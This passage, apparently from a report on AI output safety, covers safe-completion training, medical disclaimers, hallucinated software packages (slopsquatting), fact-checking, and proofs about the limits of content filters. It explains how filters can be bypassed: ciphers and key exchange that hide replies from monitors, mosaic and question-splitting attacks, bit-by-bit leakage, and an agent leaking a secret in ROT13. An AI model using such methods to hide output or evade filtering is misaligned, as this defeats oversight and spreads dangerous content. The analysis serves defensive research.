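OpenAI also changed the policy that the grades are based on. The rule on crime used to depend on whether the user was asking for instructions, but now depends on whether the reply would make a harmful act materially easier. The model may therefore describe car thieves' common methods in broad terms but may not explain how to carry them out. If a user says they intend to hurt someone, the model should refuse to give even general information.

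GPT-5, which OpenAI trained this way, declined to give figures when asked the question that o3 had answered. It referred the user to safety standards, the manufacturer's data and a licensed professional, and offered to draft a list of questions for the supplier. This reply helps someone planning a legal display more than a fixed refusal would. The reply also revealed exactly which details the model was withholding, which a uniform message would have hidden.

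Yuan and colleagues compared two experimental models that differed only in their safety training, then compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic and had another model grade the replies. In the controlled comparison, the new training made replies safer when the user's intent was unclear and left safety about the same for plainly harmless or malicious prompts. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe replies more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and 10 on malicious ones.

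In the controlled comparison, helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. The scores cover only replies that the grader considered safe, so the rise is not evidence of more harmful help. The scale gives a bare refusal 1 point, general safety advice 2 and a useful alternative 3, so a model can gain a point just by refusing more politely and informatively.

Reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy also compared replies to 2,000 prompts about crime and other wrongdoing. In the table, "more helpful" means a reviewer preferred that model's reply. The remaining comparisons were ties.

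| Models compared | Safe replies | More helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental, trained to refuse | 87% | 30% |
| Experimental, trained on safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

Mistakes also became less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, the grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking. In the controlled comparison on the same prompts, the new training made replies more helpful but no safer, so much of GPT-5's advantage here may come from its other improvements.

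OpenAI ran all these tests on its own models, mostly with its own graders. The prompts were fixed, so the results don't show how well safe-completions work against an adaptive attacker who keeps asking for a little more detail. A service can still run an output filter on the model's replies, and the filter will probably have fewer to block.

Some later researchers still use refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that does not change which requests a model refuses, but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives to its refusals.

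### The decline of medical disclaimers

A service can also deliver a doubtful answer with a warning. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) measured how often models' answers include a warning that the model is not a doctor. They collected 500 questions that patients commonly type into search engines, covering symptoms, emergencies, medicines, mental health and test results. Between February and April 2025, they asked every model each question three times.

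| Release year of the models | Models | Replies with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% |

A reply counted only if it stated that the model was not a medical professional or could not replace one. Advice to see a doctor did not count, although a patient may find it more useful. Some models may have replaced these statements with advice to see a doctor, which the study would record as a decline.

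The averages also depend on a few models. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model from 2022, and Gemini 1.5 Flash, with disclaimers in 57.2% of its replies, accounts for most of the 2024 figure. Even so, two of the four models from 2025 gave no disclaimers, and the other two gave them in no more than 2.1% of replies. All these models are more than a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

GPT-3.5 Turbo added a disclaimer to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medicines and drug interactions, where a mistake would be more dangerous.

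Sharma and colleagues also tested 1,500 medical images and report that disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure does not fit their other results. Gemini 2.0 Flash added disclaimers to between 26% and 69% of its answers, depending on the type of image, and a simple average of the four 2025 models is about 10%. The decline for images therefore looks real but smaller than reported.

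The researchers want every medical answer to carry a disclaimer suited to the seriousness of the case. They used the models' APIs, so they did not count permanent notices on a chat page, such as ChatGPT's warning that it can make mistakes. Losing the disclaimers matters only if people take notice of them, which the study did not test.

### Whether warnings change what people believe

Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, tested the notice ChatGPT shows its users. They had ChatGPT write a one-sided article claiming that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone, and randomly assigned 603 Americans to six groups. One group read the article with ChatGPT named as the author. Another read the same article followed by "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." A control group read an unrelated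 article. All participants then rated their agreement with statements on the subject of ChatGPT's article.

People who saw the notice agreed with the article's claims about as much as people who didn't, and the results were nearly six times as likely if the notice had no effect as if it had one. A third group first read 174 words explaining why AI systems produce biased and false text. They trusted AI less in general, but the article influenced them just as much.

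In a second experiment with 620 people, one group read a similar article and then a correction. The correction stated that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, and it summarised the main criticisms of the theory. This reduced the article's influence. When people read both the general explanation beforehand and the correction afterwards, the researchers could no longer detect any influence.

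The first experiment had about 100 people in each group, so it could have missed a small effect of the notice. The subject is also political, and people may change their minds less readily about politics than about a train time. But the difference between a vague notice and a specific correction makes sense, because only the correction tells readers what is wrong. Writing a correction requires knowing that the answer is mistaken, whereas ChatGPT's notice appears under both right and wrong answers.

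The evidence on medical warnings is weaker. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 invented chatbot answers about complaints such as chest pain and a child's fever. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. The researchers could not isolate these effects because they did not vary the disclaimers independently of the advice. They also recorded only what people said they would do. Still, 27% of participants thought a wrong answer about chest pain was accurate, which shows why warnings are needed.

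*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) found no significant effect from where a disclaimer appeared, but the study had only 52 participants. It also relied on participants' own ratings of how much the disclaimer had influenced them, and even those who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5 on average.

Labels that name the source of medical advice seem to matter somewhat more than these notices, but less than the advice itself. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, people found advice more credible when the label named a nurse than when it named AI, but whether the advice matched their intuitions mattered more. A label may therefore have the least effect when the model's advice is wrong but sounds right.

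Giving readers something to check appears more promising. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with a model's help. When the model's answers came with sources, people relied less on the wrong answers and more on the right ones. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, although people were more suspicious of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Adding a fluent explanation to reassure users may therefore make the model's mistakes more convincing.

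### Warnings on dangerous instructions

All these experiments concern mistaken or misleading answers, where the reader is the one at risk. Someone with chest pain wants correct advice, so a good warning gives them a reason to check the answer. The same is true of a harmless request with a hidden danger. Someone who asks which cleaning products to combine will probably welcome a warning about poisonous gas.

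A warning does not make instructions for a weapon safer, because the person who wants to build the weapon already knows that it is dangerous and can still follow the instructions. The warning may even help by confirming that the method works. For this kind of content, the service has to withhold or remove the usable details. A filter does this by blocking the reply, while safe-completion training tries to keep the model from writing the details at all.

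## Checking replies against a trusted source

Some mistakes in a reply show up only when a program compares it with a record outside the conversation. For instance, the shop's software can compare a delivery date with the courier's records. For software packages, which are ready-made code that other people have published, the similar records are public registries. Most Python packages are in PyPI, and most JavaScript packages are in npm. A command such as `pip install pillow` downloads and installs a package.

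Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. One model apparently merged two real JavaScript tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod, into "react-codeshift". According to Mynavi News' *AIが「存在しないパッケージ」を推薦、20万種類超を確認 新たな攻撃の入口に* (2026), references to the invented package spread to 237 GitHub repositories. A researcher at Aikido Security then registered the name to keep attackers from using it, and downloads began.

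An attacker could have registered the name first and put malicious code behind it. Root.cz's *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem* credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with naming this attack "slopsquatting" in April 2025. The word combines "AI slop" with "typosquatting", the older trick of registering common misspellings of a popular name.

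### How often models invent packages

In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. Of the 2.23 million package names the models gave, 19.7% were not in the package registry for either language. That share averaged 5.2% for the three commercial models and 21.7% for the 13 open ones.

Many of the invented names recurred. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced one and ran each prompt ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name came back all ten times, and in 39% it never came back. An attacker can therefore find the persistent names by asking a model ordinary programming questions.

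Those models date from 2023 and 2024. In April 2026, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) put the same prompts to DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. These models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names they gave, about the same rate as the commercial models of 2024. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, did as well as the others. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have been trained on them, which would make these rates too low.

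All five models invented the same 104 names. One malicious package could therefore reach the users of four different companies' models.

Small models that people run on their own computers still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average hallucination rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models, some with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Giving the models relevant package information before they answered lowered the rate to 11.5%.

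### Looking the name up

A program can check each name before installing anything:

```
for each package name in the reply:
    look the name up in the registry
    if the registry has the package:
        install it
    else if the registry has no such package:
        reject the name and ask the model for another
    else (the registry is down or too busy):
        wait and try again
```

Finding the package names in a reply is harder than looking them up. The name in a Python import statement can differ from the name in the registry. For example, `import cv2` loads a package registered as `opencv-python`, so a checker that looks up `cv2` may reject correct code. Churilov's earlier versions made this mistake and some others, and correcting them lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

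In JavaScript, too, a valid name can be missing from the registry. *Slopsquatting* (Schipper, 2026) gives the example of `@ember/service`, which is valid in a program that uses the Ember framework but has no registry entry of its own. Schipper also checked the 34 package names that his coding agents had proposed in a month. The only one missing from the registries was a package he had written himself and never published.

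The bigger problem is that the lookup passes any registered name, including an invented one that an attacker has since registered to distribute malicious code. The names it rejects are harmless while unregistered, because the installer finds nothing to download and stops with an error.

The check is still worth doing because the model can correct its mistake immediately, and the wrong name doesn't stay in saved code or instructions, where it could become dangerous months later. But developers should treat it as a test for broken code rather than as protection against attackers.

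Churilov found that people registered 25 of 2,282 invented package names within about six months. At least one of the 25 packages contained malware. Churilov had accidentally left the list of names shared by all five models on a public website during that time, but people registered those names no faster than the others. However, the comparison was too small to detect an increase unless the rate rose from about 1% to at least 10%.

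The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. Root.cz reports that the security company Koi Security linked the names of malicious packages in PhantomRaven, a campaign that came to light in October 2025, to slopsquatting. The threat is real, but the available counts suggest that attackers have so far taken only a small share of the names that models produce.

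A model can also name the wrong package when no attacker is involved. For a task that requires extracting tables from PDF files, it may recommend `tabula`. That package exists, but Schipper found that it formats text tables and had its last release in 2012. The right package is `tabula-py`. Churilov's rates exclude such mistakes because they count only names that didn't belong to any package when the model wrote them.

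Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, built a second check to catch such cases. Together with a registry lookup, it flagged 179 recommendations as invented. The lookup caught about half of them, and the second check flagged the other 90, which do exist on PyPI. The figure of 90 probably overstates the problem, because 36 of those flags are for the name `pil`, and `import PIL` is the correct way to load a package called Pillow. Raj and Sahu's program collects names from import statements as well as install commands, so some of these flags may be false alarms. The import statement becomes a risk when a user or an agent sees it and types `pip install pil`.

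### Evidence beyond existence

Registries accept packages from anyone with an email address, and, according to Churilov, neither PyPI nor npm reviews a newcomer's uploads. A package's presence in a registry therefore proves only that someone uploaded it. A program can look for further evidence before installing the package, though this has drawbacks.

| Evidence | What it can stop | What still gets through | Cost |
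|---|---|---|---|
| Age of the package | Names that an attacker registered recently | Old packages with misleading names, and attackers who wait | Delays for new packages |
| Publisher and linked code | Careless fakes | Fakes with convincing details, and genuine packages that attackers have taken over | False alarms on small honest projects |
| Approved list | Every package not on the list | A harmful new version of an approved package | People have to review requests and update the list |

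*Importing Phantoms* (2025) counts a package as invented if it was first registered after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends. The model can't have learned about such a package in training, so it must have guessed the name. This reasoning fails if the model can search the web, where it may have read about a legitimate new package. The test also becomes weaker over time, because a malicious package registered this year will be older than the cutoff of next year's models.

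A company can instead refuse packages less than, say, 30 days old, which gives security researchers time to find malware. If it also applies the rule to new versions of existing packages, it has to wait for urgent security fixes unless someone makes an exception.

Raj and Sahu trained a classifier on ten features of a package, but two of them provided 82% of its signal: the number of maintainers and whether the entry linked to a GitHub page. A handwritten rule using two features worked just as well. The classifier's scores were nearly perfect, but the test sets contained only 2 to 12 invented packages per model. An attacker controls much of this information and can add a GitHub link in a minute, so the rule would work much less well against someone who knew about it.

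Registries can provide stronger evidence by verifying which code project a package came from, as npm does with Trusted Publishing. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, describes a weakness in this system that affected packages with about 10 million downloads. Even when such a system works, it does not establish whether the publisher is honest.

Spracklen and colleagues consider a curated list of approved packages more effective than a registry lookup, but call it "blunt" because it needs constant checking and updating. A list of the 20,000 most popular Python packages would cover about 2% of the 857,000 names on PyPI. That may be enough for most everyday work, but a programmer with an unusual task will often have to wait for approval.

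Compiling the list of trusted packages from download counts alone would be risky. Bar Lanyado, a researcher at Lasso Security, registered an empty package called `huggingface-cli`, a name that models kept inventing. Root.cz reports that it had over 30,000 downloads in three months. Some of them probably came from programs that copy everything in the registry, but a rule based on downloads might have counted them all as evidence of quality.

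A company can combine these kinds of evidence by installing approved packages automatically and sending the rest to a reviewer, along with each package's age and publisher. The check should run in the installer as well as on the chat reply, because packages often require other packages, which the installer also downloads and which may not appear in the reply.

Checking a reply with a second model takes fewer resources but is less reliable. In Spracklen and colleagues' tests, three of four models detected their own invented names with more than 75% accuracy. Raj and Sahu passed 85 failed requests from a small Llama model to a larger one, which also failed on 71 of them. They recommend using a second model from a different family. That should help, but it would not catch the names that all five of Churilov's models invented.

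Developers can also try to prevent models from inventing package names. Spracklen and colleagues trained one DeepSeek model further on examples without invented packages, and the rate at which it invented them fell from 16.1% to 2.7%. Its success on a standard programming test also fell, from 51.4% to 25.3%. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes checking names while the model is writing them. This can restrict the model to names on a list, but a list copied from the open registry would include any names that attackers had registered.

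### Checking factual claims one at a time

Software can check ordinary statements in a similar way. Suppose the shop's assistant writes, "Your parcel left our warehouse on Tuesday. It should arrive tomorrow, and you can return it free within 30 days." A typical fact-checking filter has four steps:

1. Split the reply into separate claims. Here these are the departure date, the arrival date, free returns and the 30-day limit. The program replaces "it" and "tomorrow" with the parcel's number and the actual date, so that each claim makes sense by itself.
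2. Retrieve evidence for each claim, in this case the courier's record and the shop's returns policy.
3. Judge whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open. A language model usually does this.
4. Deliver the reply if the evidence supports every claim. Otherwise, correct or remove the faulty claims, or block the reply. The service could also deliver a doubtful claim with a warning.

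A mistake in the first step can make the result of the whole check wrong. If the reply says that returns are free for unopened goods and the program shortens this to "returns are free", the policy will contradict a claim the assistant never made.

Published systems differ mainly in how they save work. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes several of them. SAFE searches the web for every individual fact. VeriScore first selects verifiable claims, which leaves out greetings and opinions. FaStFact skips some searches when the model's confidence is high, but this risks missing high-confidence errors. *EAVer* (2026) criticises older systems for repeating searches on related claims. Its own program groups these claims and reuses the evidence.

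*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods on four collections of claims. Most of the claims came from people, so the results are only a guide to how these methods would do on chatbot replies. When the researchers replaced the systems' retrieved evidence with evidence chosen by human annotators, accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points. They conclude that finding the right evidence is the main bottleneck. On social media posts about the climate, the language models' verdicts were less accurate with retrieved evidence than with none.

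The size and style of the collection matter a lot. For scientific claims written by experts, the best system searched about 5,000 summaries of research papers and found 73% of the relevant ones in its first five results. For social media posts about the climate, the best system searched about 394,000 and found 12%. The system with the best verdicts on the expert claims scored 0.70 on them but only 0.31 on the climate posts, measured by macro-F1 (an average over the possible verdicts, from 0 to 1).

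Checking replies is much easier for a shop, which can use its own orders and a two-page returns policy, than for a general assistant, which has to search the web. Anyone can publish a web page, so a claim supported by a page is only as reliable as that page.

Even good verdicts add up to an unreliable result for a long reply. If each of 20 verdicts is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is

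0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%.

If errors were independent, each verdict would have to be right about 99.7% of the time for the whole reply to be right 95% of the time. In practice, errors are often linked, because one bad source can affect several verdicts. This makes it more likely that every verdict is right, but it also means that mistakes come in groups.

The same arithmetic is a reason not to block a whole reply over one doubtful claim. If the checker wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, it will reject at least one claim in about 64% of entirely correct 20-claim replies. Removing or correcting only the doubtful claims does less damage.

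A program should check both that a cited work exists and that it supports the sentence citing it. If it checks only that the work exists, it will accept a real article on the wrong subject, much as a registry lookup accepts `tabula`. Web addresses carry an extra risk because attackers can register the ones that models invent. Kumari reports in *What is AI squatting?* that attackers registered an invented address for a postal service 23 days after researchers had seen models recommend it.

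### Checking against formal rules

If the trusted source is a set of rules, software can sometimes replace the model's judgement with a logical proof. Amazon sells a service of this kind, Automated Reasoning checks, as part of Bedrock Guardrails. One of AWS's examples is an airline policy under which passengers must email any correction to the spelling of a name within 24 hours of buying the ticket. In simplified form, the rule might be:

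```
correction_allowed → (by_email AND hours_since_purchase ≤ 24)
```

The arrow means that if the airline allows the correction, both conditions on the right must hold. Suppose a chatbot writes, "You bought your ticket 30 hours ago, so just email us and we'll correct the name." The software translates this into three statements:

```
correction_allowed = true
by_email = true
hours_since_purchase = 30
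```

Since 30 is greater than 24, these statements contradict the rule. A program that applies the laws of logic will find the contradiction every time and can show which rule the reply broke. A language model that reads the policy and the reply would probably, but not certainly, notice the mistake.

The customer uploads a policy document, and the service breaks it into small units, translates them into logic and combines the results. The customer can then review and edit the rules. *VERAFI* (2025) says that language models translate the text into SMT-LIB, a standard language for logical problems. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* says that several models do the translation, and it tells customers to test whether it is accurate.

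Those tests are necessary because the proof covers only the translated version of the policy. The airline's policy sets conditions that a passenger must meet, but it doesn't promise that every correction will succeed. If a model translates those conditions as "if and only if", the translated policy guarantees a correction to anyone who meets them. The checker will then reason correctly from a faulty translation and approve a reply that wrongly guarantees a correction to anyone who emails in time.

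A correct translation can also be based on a false fact. If the chatbot says the customer bought the ticket 20 hours ago, the reply satisfies the rule. The airline can only find out from the booking record that the customer actually bought it 30 hours ago, so it needs a database lookup as well as a proof.

*Position* (2026) argues that a formal checker should make the final decision because a trained model that judges correctness will sometimes accept a wrong answer. This is a good argument where the problem already has an exact form, such as a timetable or a mathematical proof in a formal language. A policy in ordinary English must first be translated into a form the checker can use, so much of the uncertainty moves from the judging to the translation. Using several translators will catch random slips but may miss a misreading that they share.

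AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claims "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses, a figure AWS was still advertising in June 2026. This is the seller's own best-case figure. Customers also need to know how many wrong replies the service approves, which depends heavily on their own documents. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) acknowledges that the quality of the results depends on how well the customer has defined the policy.

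### Replies that are accurate and harmful

Checks against a trusted source are useful when a reply could do harm by being wrong. They can catch an invented software package, a false delivery date, a misquoted refund policy or a citation that doesn't support the claim it's attached to. They are less useful when every statement is true but the reply leaves out something important, such as a dangerous interaction between two medicines.

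Checking replies against a trusted source doesn't help when the information is dangerous because it is accurate. Correct instructions for making a poison would pass a fact-checker, and so would a stranger's real home address. An insult or an encouragement to self-harm may contain no factual claim to check.

Correcting mistakes can make a dangerous reply worse. If a model gives faulty instructions for a weapon and the fact-checker replaces a wrong quantity with the right one, the instructions may start to work. A service that corrects replies automatically should therefore run its filter for dangerous content on the corrected text as well as the original.

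## What has been proved about the limits of filters

A test can show that a filter stopped or missed certain attacks, but not whether a better filter could have stopped them all. Two groups of researchers have tried to prove that no filter could. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, base their arguments on the theory of computation, encryption, and the way harmless parts can combine into something harmful. Their revised version, *Position*, appeared at ICML 2024 and is separate from the 2026 paper on formal checkers whose title begins with the same word. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, add an argument based on puzzles that take a long time to solve.

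Glukhov and colleagues describe a filter as a rule that divides all possible texts into permitted and forbidden ones. The filter delivers a permitted text unchanged and replaces a forbidden text with a permitted one, such as an apology. A rule is semantic if it depends on what a text means, like a ban on instructions for tax fraud, and syntactic if it depends only on the characters, like a ban on a list of slurs. Most of their results concern semantic rules.

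### Rice's theorem and its reach

Suppose a company wants to block every program that deletes a user's files. A theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 implies that no checker can always tell correctly whether a program does this. The theorem covers any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

The proof relies on the halting problem. No program can work out, for every other program, whether that program will eventually finish. If a perfect detector of file deletion existed, we could use it to find out whether any program A finishes. We would write a program B that first runs A in isolation, where A can't touch any files, and then deletes a file. B deletes a file exactly when A finishes, so running the detector on B would solve the halting problem, which means a perfect detector is impossible.

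Glukhov and colleagues conclude that no semantic filter can correctly classify every program a language model might write. The same applies to prompts, because a prompt can contain step-by-step instructions whose result is unknown until the model carries them out.

Rice's theorem assumes machines with unlimited memory and programs of any length. A model's replies have a maximum length, so there are finitely many of them, and a complete table of correct verdicts exists in principle. A real computer also has finitely many possible states, so a program that runs for more steps than there are states must be repeating itself and will never finish. This test is impractical because even one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² states, a number with 2,467 digits. The obstacle is then the amount of computation required, but undecidability doesn't determine that amount for a finite problem, and some finite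 problems are easy to solve.

*Position* acknowledges that the theorem "does not technically apply" to real computers, but a highlighted summary in the paper calls judging text by its meaning an undecidable problem. That claim is too strong for replies of limited length.

The theorem rules out only a checker that is always right. A cautious filter could block every program it can't prove harmless, which would stop all file-deleting programs but also many good ones. The same theorem applies to antivirus software, which people use even though it misses some malware. For prompts, a service can run the model and examine the reply before delivering it, as an output filter already does.

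### A reply that could mean anything

The encryption argument applies to short replies. If the letters are numbered from A = 0 to Z = 25, a word can be encrypted by adding a secret number to each letter and subtracting 26 from any total above 25. The secret numbers are the key, and anyone who has them can subtract them to recover the word. Suppose a model replies "FBX", which is 5, 1, 23.

| Key | After subtracting the key | Message |
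|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4 | 2, 0, 19 | CAT |
| 2, 13, 17 | 3, 14, 6 | DOG |

In the second row, 1 − 13 is −12, and adding 26 gives 14, the letter O.

There are 26³ = 17,576 keys, and each turns "FBX" into a different three-letter string, so exactly one key produces each possible three-letter message. If the sender picks the key at random and uses it only once, the encrypted text reveals nothing about the message except its length. Cryptographers call this a one-time pad. A faster computer doesn't help, because trying every key produces every possible message, with no reason to prefer one. A filter that had to permit messages about dogs and block messages about cats would have no basis for deciding whether to block "FBX".

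Glukhov and colleagues prove from two premises that a filter must block everything or allow everything. The first premise is that any reversible disguise of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the recipient can undo it. The second is that the model can carry out any reversible transformation that a user describes. For any permitted text, such as "Your parcel is on its way", and any forbidden one, some reversible transformation swaps the two and leaves all other texts alone. The user may have asked for that transformation, so the sentence about the parcel may be the forbidden text in disguise, and the filter has to block it. The same reasoning applies to every other permitted text.

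The logic is sound, but the conclusion depends on a very demanding standard, under which a filter must block anything that could conceivably harm some recipient. The user also learns nothing from the swap, since they would have to write the forbidden text in the prompt to describe it. *Position* accepts that attackers usually don't know beforehand what the model would say and so need a general method, such as a cipher. An ordinary cipher produces text like "FBX", which is conspicuous, unlike the sentence about the parcel.

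The user and the model also need a key that the filter lacks. If the user writes the key in the prompt, a filter that reads the prompt has it too, and *Position* says that the strict theorem doesn't cover such filters. In an appendix to the 2023 version, Glukhov and colleagues suggest getting around this with Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which lets two parties agree on a secret while someone else reads all their messages.

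With small numbers, the two sides might openly agree on 23 and 5. The user secretly picks 6, divides 5⁶ by 23 and sends the remainder, 8. The model secretly picks 15, divides 5¹⁵ by 23 and sends the remainder, 19. The user then divides 19⁶ by 23, and the model divides 8¹⁵ by 23. Both get a remainder of 2, which is their key. Anyone could find these secret numbers by trial and error, but with primes hundreds of digits long, no known method on an ordinary computer is fast enough.

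This would defeat a filter that reads the whole conversation, but the model would have to do exact arithmetic with very large numbers, which language models often get wrong. The model can run the calculation in a code interpreter, but the company that operates the interpreter can then read the secret number. The filter can also detect that a key exchange is taking place, even if it can't find the key. Glukhov and colleagues mention a second method, in which an attacker plants a key in the training data and the model memorises it.

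Simple ciphers take much less skill to use. In an example in *Position*, GPT-4 Turbo gave unsafe answers in encrypted form, and other models did not recognise them as harmful. Rahman and Kim measured the same weakness in their agent, which leaked its secret in ROT13.

The recipient also has to cooperate by decrypting the output. An encrypted insult doesn't hurt someone who can't read it, and a browser doesn't decrypt a reply before parsing it for scripts. The argument therefore applies to users who want forbidden information and to agents that send secrets to an attacker. It doesn't weaken escaping or database parameters, which depend on characters rather than meaning.

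### Harmful wholes from harmless parts

A filter could understand every reply perfectly and still miss harm that is spread over several conversations. Glukhov and colleagues write a harmful text *w* as

*w* = *S*(*e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₙ),

where *e*₁ to *e*ₙ are harmless parts and *S* is the plan for putting them together. Their example is spyware made of components that also have ordinary uses. The user requests each component in a separate conversation, perhaps from a different account or another company's model, so no filter ever has all of them. They call this a mosaic prompt. They also point out that Isaac Asimov described the same loophole in his robot fiction, where several robots each perform an innocent step and together poison someone.

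The user has to know the plan, meaning which parts to request and how to combine them. Every useful filter permits single letters, so a user could request any text one letter at a time, but a user who knows which letters to request already has the text. The model helps more when the parts contain more of the required knowledge. It saves an experienced programmer some typing, but a beginner would also need the plan, which Glukhov and colleagues think the model itself might sometimes supply.

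Their most extreme case is a filter that permits only two replies, such as "Yes" and "No". The user asks the model to work out a forbidden answer without showing it, convert it to bits (ones and zeros), and say "Yes" if the first bit is 1. In the next conversation, the user asks about the second bit. A 1,000-character answer, at eight bits per character, takes 8,000 questions. With 1,024 permitted replies, each reply carries 10 bits, so 800 questions are enough. Only a filter that permits a single reply leaks nothing this way.

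This attack is weak in practice. The model would have to produce the same hidden answer in thousands of separate conversations, but models normally choose their words partly at random. If the wording changes once, the later digits no longer fit together. The prompts must also contain odd instructions about digits, which an input filter could block, and *Position* acknowledges that the attack depends on lax input filtering.

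### Replies from a fixed list

Glukhov and colleagues consider semantic filtering unreliable, so they propose allowing only a fixed set of outputs, which they call prompt templates. One template for summarising emails is "[Sender's Name] requests a meeting on [Meeting Date] at [Meeting Time] for [Meeting Topic]." A classifier chooses the template that fits best, and the software stores the details for the gaps separately. Developers can check every template before the service opens.

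This defeats ordinary encryption, because an encrypted reply would have to match one of the templates by chance. There are about 4 × 10⁵⁶ possible strings of 40 letters, so with 100 templates of that length, the probability of a match is around 2.5 × 10⁻⁵⁵.

The check covers the templates but not the text that fills their gaps. If the user sees a meeting topic taken from an attacker's email, that topic can contain anything. The method is safer when ordinary software handles the text in the gaps. A calendar program can accept a date and reject everything else, while the model that plans the next step works from the template alone.

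Glukhov and colleagues build this into an access-control system adapted from military security models of the 1970s. Each user, model, file and tool has a security level, and a tool accepts instructions only from its own level or above. A stranger's email has a low level, so the calendar tool won't accept instructions from it. A template lets the email lead to one approved action without passing on the email's wording.

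Restricting a service to approved templates also blocks nearly all the harmless things a model could say. If the prompts come from a fixed list too, and the model always answers the same prompt in the same way, the company can store the answers in a table and switch the model off. A shop might accept these limits for questions about orders. But approving each template separately doesn't rule out harm from a combination of replies. Twenty templates can form 3.2 million sequences of five, too many for people to check.

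### Measuring how much an attacker learns

A filter that judges each reply as permitted or forbidden can't register small amounts of help that add up. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, instead measure how much the replies change an attacker's belief in the correct answer to a forbidden question:

leakage = *p*(after) × log( *p*(after) / *p*(before) ).

Here *p*(before) and *p*(after) are the probabilities that the attacker gives to the correct answer before and after the conversation. The logarithm alone would give a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% the same score as a rise from 10% to 90%, since both are ninefold. Multiplying by the final probability makes the first score 0.02 and the second 1.98, using natural logarithms.

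The experiment used biology and chemistry questions that a filter called Llama Guard 3 had flagged as unsafe. They came from WMDP, a public multiple-choice test that serves as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. A small attacker model broke each question into innocent-looking ones, sent them to a larger model and combined the answers. Llama Guard checked every prompt and reply. For comparison, the same attacker models also used PAIR, an automated jailbreak method that repeatedly rewords a prompt. An attack typically took six exchanges.

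| Attacker model and method | Leakage, biology | Leakage, chemistry | Flags per attack (biology, chemistry) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, splitting the question | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.34, 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B, PAIR | 0.43 | 0.32 | 1.15, 2.07 |
| Llama 8B, splitting the question | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.03, 0.11 |
| Llama 8B, PAIR | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.13, 0.58 |

For scale, a rise from 25% (a blind guess among four answers) to about 81% would score 0.95. Splitting leaked more than PAIR in all four comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in all but chemistry with the Mistral attacker.

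This is good evidence that harmless answers can together reveal a forbidden fact, but weaker evidence that they can reveal a forbidden procedure, because the attacker only had to recognise the right answer among the options. The filter was also a small open model that read one exchange at a time.

Glukhov and colleagues then define a defence that limits the expected leakage over a fixed number of questions. One way to enforce the limit is randomised response, in which the service sometimes sends an empty reply, and does so more often when the real reply's worst-case leakage is higher. In a simplified example where a reply could leak 0.5 units and the limit for each reply is 0.1, the service can deliver that reply at most one time in five. If leaks add up across replies and the limit for each user is 2 units, the user gets 20 questions.

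They prove that any defence with such a guarantee makes the model less useful, because the same fact can serve a good or a bad purpose. A chemistry student who asks the attacker's question also gets an empty reply four times out of five. The company would also have to estimate what attackers already know and stop people from getting another 20 questions by opening a second account. The measure is good for comparing defences in a laboratory, but it would be hard to enforce as a limit on a public service.

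### Puzzles that take time to open

Glukhov and colleagues' encryption argument works only if the user and the model share a secret. Ball and colleagues avoid this requirement with a time-lock puzzle, which its creator can produce quickly but nobody else can solve without a long computation. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced these puzzles in 1996 to send messages that can't be read until later.

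In their version, the creator multiplies two secret primes to get *n*, then publishes *n*, a starting number *r* and a number of steps *t*. The solution is

*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*,

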